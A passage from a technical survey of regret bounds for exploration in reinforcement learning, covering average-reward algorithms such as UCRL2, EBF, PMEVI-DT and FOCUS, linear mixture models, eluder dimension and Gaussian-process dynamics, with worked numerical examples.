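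The first term is the model error. P̃ and P are both plausible, so their L1 distance is of order √(S/N), and the error at each step is of order D√(S/N). Counts stay fixed during a phase, but this only raises the pigeonhole bound on the sum of 1/√N from 2√(SAT) to (√2 + 1)√(SAT). The model errors therefore add up to order D√S·√(SAT) = DS√(AT). The second term is mean-zero noise and adds order D√T.

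The third term cancels from step to step within a phase, leaving the difference between h̃ at the end and at the start, which is at most D. It does not cancel between phases because h̃ changes when the agent replans, so each policy change can add up to D to the regret. The doubling rule limits the number of phases to SA·log₂(8T/(SA)). For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 million steps, this is 877 phases, which add at most about 17,500 to the regret if D = 20. If the agent replanned at every step, this argument would allow a regret of up to D per step.

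The theorem holds for every communicating problem, every starting state and every T above 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ 34·DS·√( AT·ln(T/δ) ).

In the example, the rate DS√(AT) is 1.8 million, but with the constant and δ = 0.01 the bound is 281 million, 14 times the trivial limit T. The bound falls below T only when T reaches about 5 billion steps. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) report in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* that UCRL2 is also slow to start learning in experiments. After a million steps in the example, the L1 limit rules out no transition model for a state-action pair visited fewer than about 700 times.

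Another drawback of long phases is that an agent may keep a bad policy for a long time. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) replaces the doubling rule with one that makes the regret of exploration grow logarithmically instead of linearly, without increasing the total regret.

### The lower bound

Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). The bound holds when S and A are at least 10, D ≥ 20·log_A S and T ≥ DSA.

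A hard problem for the agent has two states, with rewards 0 and 1, and the agent switches between them with probability 4/D per step. In the state without reward, one action has a slightly higher switching probability, 4/D + ε. Always taking it raises the average reward from 1/2 by about εD/16. Because switches are rare, the agent needs order 1/(Dε²) trials to tell two actions apart. Testing every action in S/2 copies of the problem therefore takes order SA/(Dε²) steps. If ε is about √(SA/(DT)), T steps are not enough to identify the better action, and the total loss is of order T·εD = √(DSAT).

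In the example this rate is 126,000, smaller than UCRL2's by a factor of √(DS), or about 14.

### Removing √D

The factor √D comes from treating every next-state value as if it could vary by D at every step. As with H in episodes, the variances add up to less. For any policy that takes optimal actions, the equation for h* gives h* − Ph* = r − ρ*, which is at most 1 in size. The one-step variance is P(h*²) − (Ph*)². Along the agent's path, P(h*²) equals the square of h* at the next state, apart from noise. The variances therefore sum to about

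Σ_t [ h*² − (Ph*)² ] = Σ_t (h* − Ph*)·(h* + Ph*) ≤ 2·span·T,

if we set the lowest value of h* to zero. The average variance per step is thus of order span, not span². Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, use variances in this way to obtain a regret of order √(DΓSAT) for UCRL2B, which puts a Bernstein limit on each transition probability. If some action can lead to every state, Γ = S and a factor of √S remains.

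### Removing √S

In episodic tasks, the V* split removes √S because V^k is at least V* at every state, which keeps the correction small. In a continuing task, optimism ensures only that ρ̃ is at least ρ*. The optimistic bias h̃ can be too high at some states and too low at others, so the same argument gives no bound on h̃ − h*. A smaller bonus does not solve this. The SCAL+ algorithm in *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Discrete and Continuous Average Reward MDPs* has a bonus without √Γ, but its regret bound still contains √Γ.

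Several published claims about this gap were wrong or unsupported. Agrawal and Jia (2017) claimed a rate of D√(SAT) for a posterior sampling algorithm, but their proof contained a mistake about how fast averages of random draws concentrate. Bourel and colleagues give the corrected rate as DS√(AT) up to logarithms for T ≥ S⁴A³. This rate is no better than UCRL2's.

REGAL, an algorithm by Bartlett and Tewari (2009), has a regret bound that depends on the span instead of D, provided the agent knows an upper limit on the span. A second version was meant to work without that knowledge, but *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) identifies an error in its proof, which uses a guessed phase length where it needs a lower limit on the actual one. Bartlett and Tewari also stated a lower bound on regret that grows linearly with a measure of travel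 time between states. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the known techniques prove only a lower bound that grows with the square root of that measure, and conjectures that regret of order √(DSAT) is attainable.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration* (Ortner, 2018) avoids the extra factor of √S by setting a confidence interval for the average reward of each policy instead of for each transition distribution. The regret bound scales as √(t_mix·SAT), where t_mix is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters under any policy. The agent needs an upper limit on t_mix, and every policy must settle into a single long-run distribution over states. The algorithm also loops over all A^S policies, which is about a million for 10 states and 4 actions.

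*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) presents EBF, an algorithm that reaches regret √(cSAT) for weakly communicating problems, where c is a known upper limit on the span. EBF estimates differences in h* from the agent's own path. Under optimal play, the sum of r_t − ρ* on the way from one state to another has expected value h*(first) − h*(second). In the machine example, going from working to broken takes two runs on average, each with reward 1, so the expected sum is 2·(1 − 2/3) = 2/3, which matches the difference computed above. EBF plans only with bias functions that fit these observed sums, which keeps h̃ close enough to h* for the correction to be small. However, its planning step is a joint search over policies, models and bias functions, and no efficient method for it is known.

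In the same year, Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, announced a √(DSAT) regret bound for UCRL-V, which plans efficiently and needs no prior knowledge. UCRL-V bounds the probability of every set of next states separately and replans somewhat earlier than the doubling rule would. Later work does not treat this result as settled. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, call EBF the only earlier method with the optimal rate and present their own algorithm, PMEVI-DT, as the first tractable method to achieve it. No published work confirms or refutes the UCRL-V bound, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

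PMEVI-DT starts from any standard set of plausible models, including UCRL2's, and changes extended value iteration in two ways. After each round, it projects the values onto the bias functions consistent with the data. It also caps the optimistic average of the next values at P̂u plus a Bernstein bonus. It does not require the span as an input, but its bound has a second term of order c·S^{5/2}A^{3/2}·T^{9/20}, which grows almost as fast as √T.

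*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) introduces FOCUS, which uses bonuses instead of a set of models, as UCBVI does. FOCUS discounts future rewards by a factor γ = 1 − 1/T per step. Discounted values are finite, so the planned values can again be optimistic at every state. FOCUS also clips the planned values so that none exceeds the lowest by more than a limit, which it sets to twice the span if the span is known. It replans when a count reaches a power of two and iterates until the values converge.

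The table uses S = 10 and A = 4, with the span and diameter both equal to 20. The last column follows the comparison by Zamir and colleagues and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Regret rate | Must know a limit on the span | Efficient planning | Steps until the optimal rate holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | no | yes | never |
| EBF | √(cSAT) | yes | no | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
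| PMEVI-DT | √(cSAT) | no | yes | 10⁶⁵ |
| FOCUS, span known | √(cSAT) | yes | yes | 80,000 |
| FOCUS, span unknown | √(cSAT) | no | yes | 1.6 million |

When the span is known, FOCUS has a remainder of order c·S²A. Zamir and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no algorithm can have a remainder that grows more slowly than c², and their algorithm's remainder is c²S³A. If the span is known and transitions are deterministic, the whole bound is of order c·SA (800 in the example) and grows only logarithmically with T.

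### Discounted rewards

Discounted tasks also continue forever, but no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95. In 2021 He, Zhou and Gu proved a regret bound of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^{1.5} for UCBVI-γ, a discounted version of UCBVI. They define the regret at step t as V*(s_t) minus the agent's expected discounted reward from s_t onward, and sum this difference over all steps.

Zamir and colleagues use a definition by Liu and Su (2021), which puts the loss on the scale of a single step:

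Regret_γ(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [ (1 − γ)·V*(s_t) − r_t ].

On this scale, the optimal rate is √(SAT/(1 − γ)). With 20 million steps and γ = 0.95, this rate is 126,000, the same as for stationary episodes of 20 steps.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state, not from the states an optimal policy would have reached. Suppose an agent can stay in a state with a reward of 1 per step, or take an action that also gives 1 but moves it permanently to a state with a reward of 0.5 per step. After moving, the agent receives 0.5 less per step than if it had stayed. Its regret is zero under Liu and Su's definition. Under He, Zhou and Gu's definition with γ = 0.95, its regret is about 190 if it spent many steps in the first state before moving, and the regret stops growing after the move. Discounted regret bounds therefore need no assumption about which states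 the agent can reach.

In weakly communicating problems, discounted regret also limits average-reward regret:

Regret(T) ≤ (1 − γ)·span(V*)·T + Regret_γ(T).

With γ = 1 − 1/T, the first term is the span of V*, which is at most twice the span of h*. But the rate √(SAT/(1 − γ)) becomes √(SA)·T, which is worse than the trivial bound T. The conversion works for FOCUS because its bound on discounted regret depends on the span of V* instead of 1/(1 − γ).

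## Problems too large to count visits

A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, and an agent that controls the arm may never see the same state twice. Its visit counts are then zero almost everywhere, so nearly every bonus is at its cap and the plan is arbitrary. Better use of the counts would not help, because the minimax rate √(H³SAK) exceeds the trivial limit HK once SA exceeds K/H. For H = 20 and a million episodes, that threshold is 12,500 states with four actions each. In a larger problem, an agent can have low regret only if the transitions in different states are related, so that data from one state help predict others.

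### Mixtures of known models

In a linear mixture model, the true transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known models,

P_h(s'|s,a) = θ_1·P_1(s'|s,a) + … + θ_d·P_d(s'|s,a),

and the agent knows everything except the weights θ, which may differ from step to step. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, give the example of a network of queues with unknown arrival and processing rates.

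Suppose the machine from the first section has a temperature gauge with a million possible readings. Two known models predict how likely the machine is to break at each temperature, and the true probability is 0.6 times the first prediction plus 0.4 times the second. If the first model gives a breakdown probability of 0.3 at some temperature and the second gives 0.8, the true probability there is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. The weights are the same at every temperature, so every run of the machine helps the agent estimate the same two numbers.

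UCRL-VTR, the algorithm of Ayoub and colleagues, estimates the weights by value-targeted regression. For each state-action pair it visits in episode k, the agent computes the average planned value of the next state under each known model, x_i = Σ_s' P_i(s'|s,a)·V^k(s'). The true average PV^k is θ·x. If a working machine is worth 1.6 at the next step and a broken one 1, then x = (1.42, 1.12) and θ·x = 1.30. The agent observes the value of the state it reaches, either 1.6 or 1, which is a noisy measurement of 1.30. It chooses the estimate θ̂ that minimizes the squared differences between θ̂·x and these observations over all past visits, plus a small penalty λ|θ̂|². The agent computes V^k before the next state occurs, so the noise in each measurement has mean zero even though the planned values change between episodes.

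### An ellipsoid instead of counts

A d × d matrix takes the place of the visit counts:

G = λI + Σ x xᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over past visits. The uncertainty at a new input x is u(x) = xᵀG⁻¹x, which takes the place of 1/N. With d = 1 and every input equal to 1, it is 1/(λ + n) after n visits.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved the matching concentration inequality in 2011. With high probability, after every number of visits,

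(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ G (θ̂ − θ) ≤ β², with β of order H√d up to logarithms.

The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is narrow in directions where the agent has a lot of data. The inequality is called "self-normalized" because the matrix used to measure the error is built from the same inputs that produced the error, and it holds however the agent chose those inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |(θ̂ − θ)·x| ≤ β√u(x), so the agent can use the right-hand side as the bonus.

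The proof does not need to split V^k into V* and V^k − V*, because V^k enters only through x and the bound on θ̂ − θ holds for every x at once. Holding for every x adds a factor of √d to β, much as the L1 bound adds a factor of √S.

### The elliptical potential lemma

The sum of u over all visits now has to be small, as the sum of 1/N was in the tabular case. The elliptical potential lemma supplies this bound. If no input is longer than L, then over n visits

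Σ min{1, u_t} ≤ 2d·ln(1 + nL²/(dλ)),

where u_t is the uncertainty at the input of visit t, computed just before that visit. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) and *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) contain short proofs, which together have three steps.

1. Adding x xᵀ to G multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + u_t. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to β^d/√(det G), so at a fixed β an input with high uncertainty shrinks the ellipsoid a lot.
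2. Since min{1, u} ≤ 2·ln(1 + u), the sum is at most 2·ln(det G_n / det G_0), where G_0 = λI and G_n is the matrix after n visits.
3. The determinant is the product of d eigenvalues, which sum to at most dλ + nL². The product is largest when they are equal, so det G_n is at most (λ + nL²/d)^d.

With d = 5, L = λ = 1 and a million visits, the sum is at most about 122. Each visit to an input with u above 1 at least doubles the determinant, so the agent can make at most 88 such visits, however many states there are.

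The tabular sum is the special case in which x has a 1 in the position of the visited state-action pair and zeros elsewhere. Then G is diagonal, with entry λ + N for each pair, and u is 1/(λ + N). The lemma with d = SA bounds the sum of these terms by order SA·ln n, as the pigeonhole argument does.

### Regret with mixture models

On the good event, each visit contributes at most 2β√u to the regret, because the bonus and the model error are each at most β√u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √u over HK visits is at most √(HK·Σu). With separate weights for each step, Σu is of order dH, and the total is of order H√d·H√(dK) = d√(H⁴K). If the dynamics are stationary, the agent pools all steps, and the rate falls to d√(H³K), which Ayoub and colleagues prove. (Their abstract gives d√(H³T) with T counting steps, which is larger by √H.)

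Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, brought in variances, as Azar and colleagues had done for tabular problems. Their algorithm UCRL-VTR+ divides each squared error in the regression by an upper estimate of the variance of the next state's value, so that noisy observations count for less. It gets the variance from a second regression, which predicts the square of the next value. A Bernstein version of the self-normalized inequality replaces R√d in the radius by σ√d + R, where R is the largest possible noise and σ its standard deviation. After the weighting, β is of order √d. By the law of total variance, the weights sum to order KH² + KH³/d, and the regret is

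Õ( √(d²H³K + dH⁴K) + d²H³ + d³H² ).

When d is at least H and K is large, the bound matches the paper's lower bound of order d√(H³K). The table uses d = 20, H = 20 and K = one million episodes, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Dynamics | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-VTR | stationary | d√(H³K) | 1.8 million |
| UCRL-VTR | stage-dependent | d√(H⁴K) | 8.0 million |
| UCRL-VTR+, leading term | stage-dependent | √(d²H³K + dH⁴K) | 2.5 million |
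| UCRL-VTR+, remainder | stage-dependent | d²H³ + d³H² | 6.4 million |
| Lower bound | stage-dependent | d√(H³K) | 1.8 million |

None of these numbers depends on S or A, so they are the same for ten states and for a billion. For small tabular problems, however, the bounds are worse than those of tabular methods. A tabular problem is a mixture model with one known model for each combination of state, action and next state, so d = S²A, or 400 in the running example. The rate d√(H³K) is then 36 million, compared with 566,000 for tabular methods.

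Ayoub and colleagues tested how much the value targets and the optimism each contribute. On RiverSwim chains of three to five states, UCRL-VTR had much lower regret than the competing algorithms, which barely learned a good policy in 100,000 episodes. When occasional random actions replaced optimism, learning from value targets did worse than a count-based model. In another test problem, only the first of two decisions affects the reward, but the second leads to many different end states. UCRL-VTR quickly found the right first decision although its learned model was poor, while an optimistic algorithm that predicted the next state was still exploring the second. These were tabular problems with at most a few states on the path to reward, so the results support the algorithm's design but not the theoretical regret rates.

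Planning is a separate difficulty because the agent needs Σ_s' P_i(s'|s,a)·V(s') for every known model. With very many states, it can compute these sums efficiently only if the models have a special form. For general model classes, Ayoub and colleagues call optimistic planning computationally intractable.

In linear Markov decision processes, a related class, the features of each state-action pair are known but the distributions they combine are not. Neu and Pike-Burke extend their equivalence between sets of models and bonuses to this class. In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) prove that LSVI-UCB++, an algorithm with a near-optimal √K rate, has regret of order at most d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, where Δ is the smallest positive gap between actions. They also show that any algorithm in a broad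 class that keeps an ellipsoidal bonus throughout can have regret of order d²H³/Δ. Their lower bound for all algorithms is only dH³·ln K/Δ, so it is open whether an agent without such bonuses could reduce the regret by a factor of d. The d⁶H⁵ term is very large and, with d = H = 20, exceeds HK until about ten trillion episodes.

### The eluder dimension

When the models are not linear in their parameters, there is no matrix G and no determinant. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) instead use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy had introduced for bandits. It measures how many inputs in a row can each be hard to predict from the ones before. Osband and Van Roy assume that the true dynamics belong to a known class of functions. An input x is dependent on earlier inputs at scale ε if any two functions in the class that nearly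 agree on the earlier inputs, with squared differences summing to at most ε², differ by at most ε at x. Otherwise x is independent of them. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each one is independent of those before it, at some scale no smaller than ε.

The eluder dimension is at most n for n possible inputs, and of order d, up to logarithms, for linear functions with d parameters. It can be large even when predicting the results of random inputs is easy. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 codes opens a door. The class then has 10,000 functions, one for each code that might be correct. A failed attempt rules out only one function, so the eluder dimension is 9,999. But if the codes are drawn at random, a learner can predict "stays shut" every time and almost always be right.

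The regret proof sums widths, where the width at x is the largest disagreement at x between two functions in the confidence set. The squared differences between any two functions in this set sum to at most 4β over past inputs, where β is now the squared radius. If two of them differ by more than ε at x, their squared differences must sum to more than ε² on every group of past inputs on which x depends. There can be at most 4β/ε² disjoint groups like this, so the number of inputs with width above ε is at most about 4β/ε² times the eluder dimension. This is order 1/ε² inputs per dimension, just as a tabular agent needs order 1/ε² visits per state-action pair.

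Adding up the widths gives order √(d_E·β·T), where d_E is the eluder dimension. The confidence radius depends on d_K, which measures how many functions it takes to approximate the class to a given accuracy. Osband and Van Roy show that posterior sampling has Bayesian regret of order √(d_K·d_E·T), multiplied by a factor for how strongly the value depends on the next state. Optimistic value-targeted regression has regret of order √(H³·d_K·d_E·K) when the dynamics are stationary. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) proves a Uniform-PAC guarantee for a variant, bounding the number of episodes with a suboptimality gap above ε by order H³·d_K·d_E/ε². *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) extends the summation argument from squared differences to absolute ones.

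### Optimistic maximum likelihood

An agent can also compare models by how probable they make its data. It keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within some margin of the best one, then picks the model and policy that together give the highest value. With M candidate models, a margin of ln(M/δ) is enough to keep the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. Under the true model, the ratio of a wrong model's likelihood to the true model's has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds M/δ with probability at most δ/M. By a union bound over the M models, the probability that any of these ratios exceeds M/δ is at most δ. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, the margin is 11.5, however much data the agent has. The agent's choices of actions do not affect the ratio, because they contribute the same factor to both likelihoods.

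The proof assumes that the model class contains the true model. It sums, over episodes, the distance between the probabilities that the chosen model and the true model assign to everything the agent could observe. An eluder argument then shows that these distances cannot stay large.

The method can work even when the agent cannot observe the state. Lumbreras, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory*, apply it to a quantum system with a hidden memory, where the agent chooses measurements and sees only their outcomes. They assume that a fixed linear map can recover the post-measurement state from the outcome statistics without amplifying errors too much. The regret then grows like √K, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. In one application the agent extracts energy from the system, and its regret equals the energy it wastes.

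### Information gain for continuous dynamics

*Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) covers systems whose next state is a vector s' = Wφ(s,a) + noise, with known features φ, an unknown matrix W and Gaussian noise. The number of features, d, can be infinite, and a bound that grows with d is then useless.

The elliptical potential has a form that does not include d. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) bounds the sum of uncertainties, each computed just after the visit, by ln det(I + C/λ), where C is the n × n table of inner products between all pairs of inputs. If λ is the noise variance and the agent's prior belief is a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), half of this quantity is the information gain, the amount that the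 observations reveal about the unknown function. If all n inputs are the same vector of length 1, ln det(I + C/λ) is ln(1 + n/λ). If they are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, the agent learns nothing about one input from another, and the quantity is n·ln(1 + 1/λ), which grows linearly in n.

Kakade and colleagues fit W by regularized least squares and plan optimistically over an ellipsoid. Their regret is of order

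√( γ·(γ + d_s + ln K + H)·V_max·HK ),

where γ is the largest expected value of the log-determinant for any algorithm, d_s is the dimension of the state, and V_max is the largest second moment of an episode's total cost. Only this moment has to be finite, so single costs may be unbounded. The planning step is NP-hard in general, and the theorem assumes that the agent can carry it out.

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) made optimistic planning more practical by letting the planner choose, as an extra control input, where in the model's uncertainty range the next state falls. An ordinary planner can then handle the enlarged problem. The regret bound is of order H^{3/2}·Γ^{(H+1)/2}·√T, where Γ is the largest possible information gain. With Γ = 10 and H = 20, the factor Γ^{(H+1)/2} alone is about 30 billion.

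### Posterior sampling on an unbounded state space

Gaussian noise can push a state arbitrarily far from the origin, which invalidates several earlier bounds. For common kernels (the functions that set how strongly a Gaussian process correlates its values at two inputs), the largest possible information gain Γ grows linearly in T on an unbounded space, so even a bound of order √(ΓT) is linear in T. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, solve this problem for an agent that uses posterior sampling instead of optimism. They assume that the true dynamics are drawn from the agent's Gaussian process prior, that the agent knows the rewards, and that both the rewards and the kernel are bounded.

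As in tabular posterior sampling, the agent draws a model at random from its posterior distribution, here a dynamics function, and plays the best policy for it. Given the data so far, the drawn function and the true function have the same distribution, so the optimal values in the drawn model and the real environment are equal on average. The expected regret is therefore the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy in the drawn model and its value in the real environment. The tabular proofs used optimism to reach the same gap. The simulation lemma turns this gap into a sum of one-step errors, each at most of order H/σ times the distance between the next states that the two functions predict, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

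Next, Flynn and colleagues show that the agent stays near the origin. If the current state lies within radius R, the next state is at most the largest value of the dynamics function within that radius, plus noise. Because the kernel is bounded, this largest value typically grows only like √(ln R), so the limits do not snowball over the H steps. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, all states in the run stay within a radius of order √((d_s + d_a)·ln T), where d_a is the dimension of the action. On this ball the information gain grows slowly enough for the usual sums to work. The result is a Bayesian regret of order

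H·√( (d_s + d_a)·γ·T·ln T ),

where γ is now the expected information gain of the data that the agent actually collects.

Most earlier bounds contained Γ instead of √Γ, which can make them vacuous when the dynamics are rough. Matérn kernels have a parameter ν, and larger values give smoother functions. With two state and two action dimensions and ν = 1/2, Γ can grow like T^{0.8}. A bound of order Γ√T then grows like T^{1.3}, faster than the trivial linear bound, while √(ΓT) grows like T^{0.9}. For ν = 5/2, the exponents are 0.94 and 0.72.

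The experiments were small, with 100 episodes of 20 steps on a navigation task with these dimensions, using four kernels and 20 random seeds. Regret was sublinear for all four kernels and lower for smoother ones. It grew at close to the predicted rates and rose about linearly with H. The constants in the theory are still loose. If the prior and noise variances and the kernel's smoothness constant are all 1 and actions have length at most 1, the proven radius after these 2,000 steps is about 1,060 noise standard deviations.

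The proof does not apply to a single fixed problem, because the true function and the drawn function then have different distributions. Flynn and colleagues leave that case open. It is also unknown whether √(γT) is the best possible rate. They exclude linear kernels, which are unbounded, because the bound on the states could then grow exponentially.

### When no model in the class is right

Every bound above assumes that the class contains the true model or that the prior is correct. If even the best model in the class has an L1 error of ε in its transition probabilities, more data cannot remove that error. By the simulation lemma, an agent that plans with this model can lose up to εH(H − 1)/2 in every episode, so its total regret can grow linearly in K.

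With H = 20 and ε = 0.01, the loss is up to 1.9 per episode. In the example with d = 20, the accumulated loss can exceed the leading term of the UCRL-VTR+ regret bound after about 1.8 million episodes. With ε = 0.001, this takes about 180 million episodes. A slightly inaccurate model class can therefore be the better choice when the number of episodes is limited, if it has far fewer parameters than an accurate one.

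The confidence set also fails, because its radius β hardly grows with the data while the fitting errors from the wrong class add up. After enough visits, the set may exclude even the best model in the class, and the planned values may no longer be optimistic. The agent can then stop exploring too early, as a greedy agent does. Ayoub and colleagues remark, without giving details, that a larger β restores the bound. In the linear case, biases of size εH at K visits can shift the estimate by at most εH√K in the norm weighted by G. Adding this amount to β and summing the bonuses with the elliptical potential lemma gives extra regret of order εH²√d·K. This is up to √d times the loss from planning with the best model.

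The loss can also be far below εH². If the model is badly wrong only about details that don't affect later reward, the loss is zero, as in the test with the irrelevant end states.

### Neural network models

For a neural network, the error ε of the class is unknown, and so is a radius β that would make the confidence set valid. Agents can use the disagreement between several separately trained networks as a substitute, but no theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the range of their predictions.

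The eluder dimension does not help with neural networks either, because it can be enormous even for a single artificial neuron. Suppose a neuron has 30 inputs x and 30 weights w, all +1 or −1, and computes max(0, w·x − 29). Its output is 1 if x equals w and 0 for every other input. The eluder dimension of this class is at least 2³⁰ − 1, more than a billion. This reflects the real difficulty of the problem, since an agent that can learn w only by trying inputs needs about half a billion attempts on average. Guarantees for neural networks must therefore depend on some property of the task that rules out such cases.

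Deep agents can do well without this theory. MuZero, a 2019 system that plans with a learned network, trains its model on values, much as UCRL-VTR does, but explores without optimism. It was highly competitive on 57 Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that careful exploration is optional in some environments and necessary in others, such as RiverSwim. In 2020, Kakade and colleagues reported competitive results for their optimistic method, which uses fixed features instead of trained networks, on standard control benchmarks and on manipulation with a robot hand.

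Later work has moved toward combining optimism with sampling. Flynn and colleagues describe two 2025 papers by Bayrooti and co-authors that use Gaussian processes to model rewards and dynamics jointly. One proposes an optimistic form of posterior sampling but proves no regret bound. The other proves a bound for ordinary posterior sampling, but only for deterministic dynamics, and it implicitly assumes bounded states.
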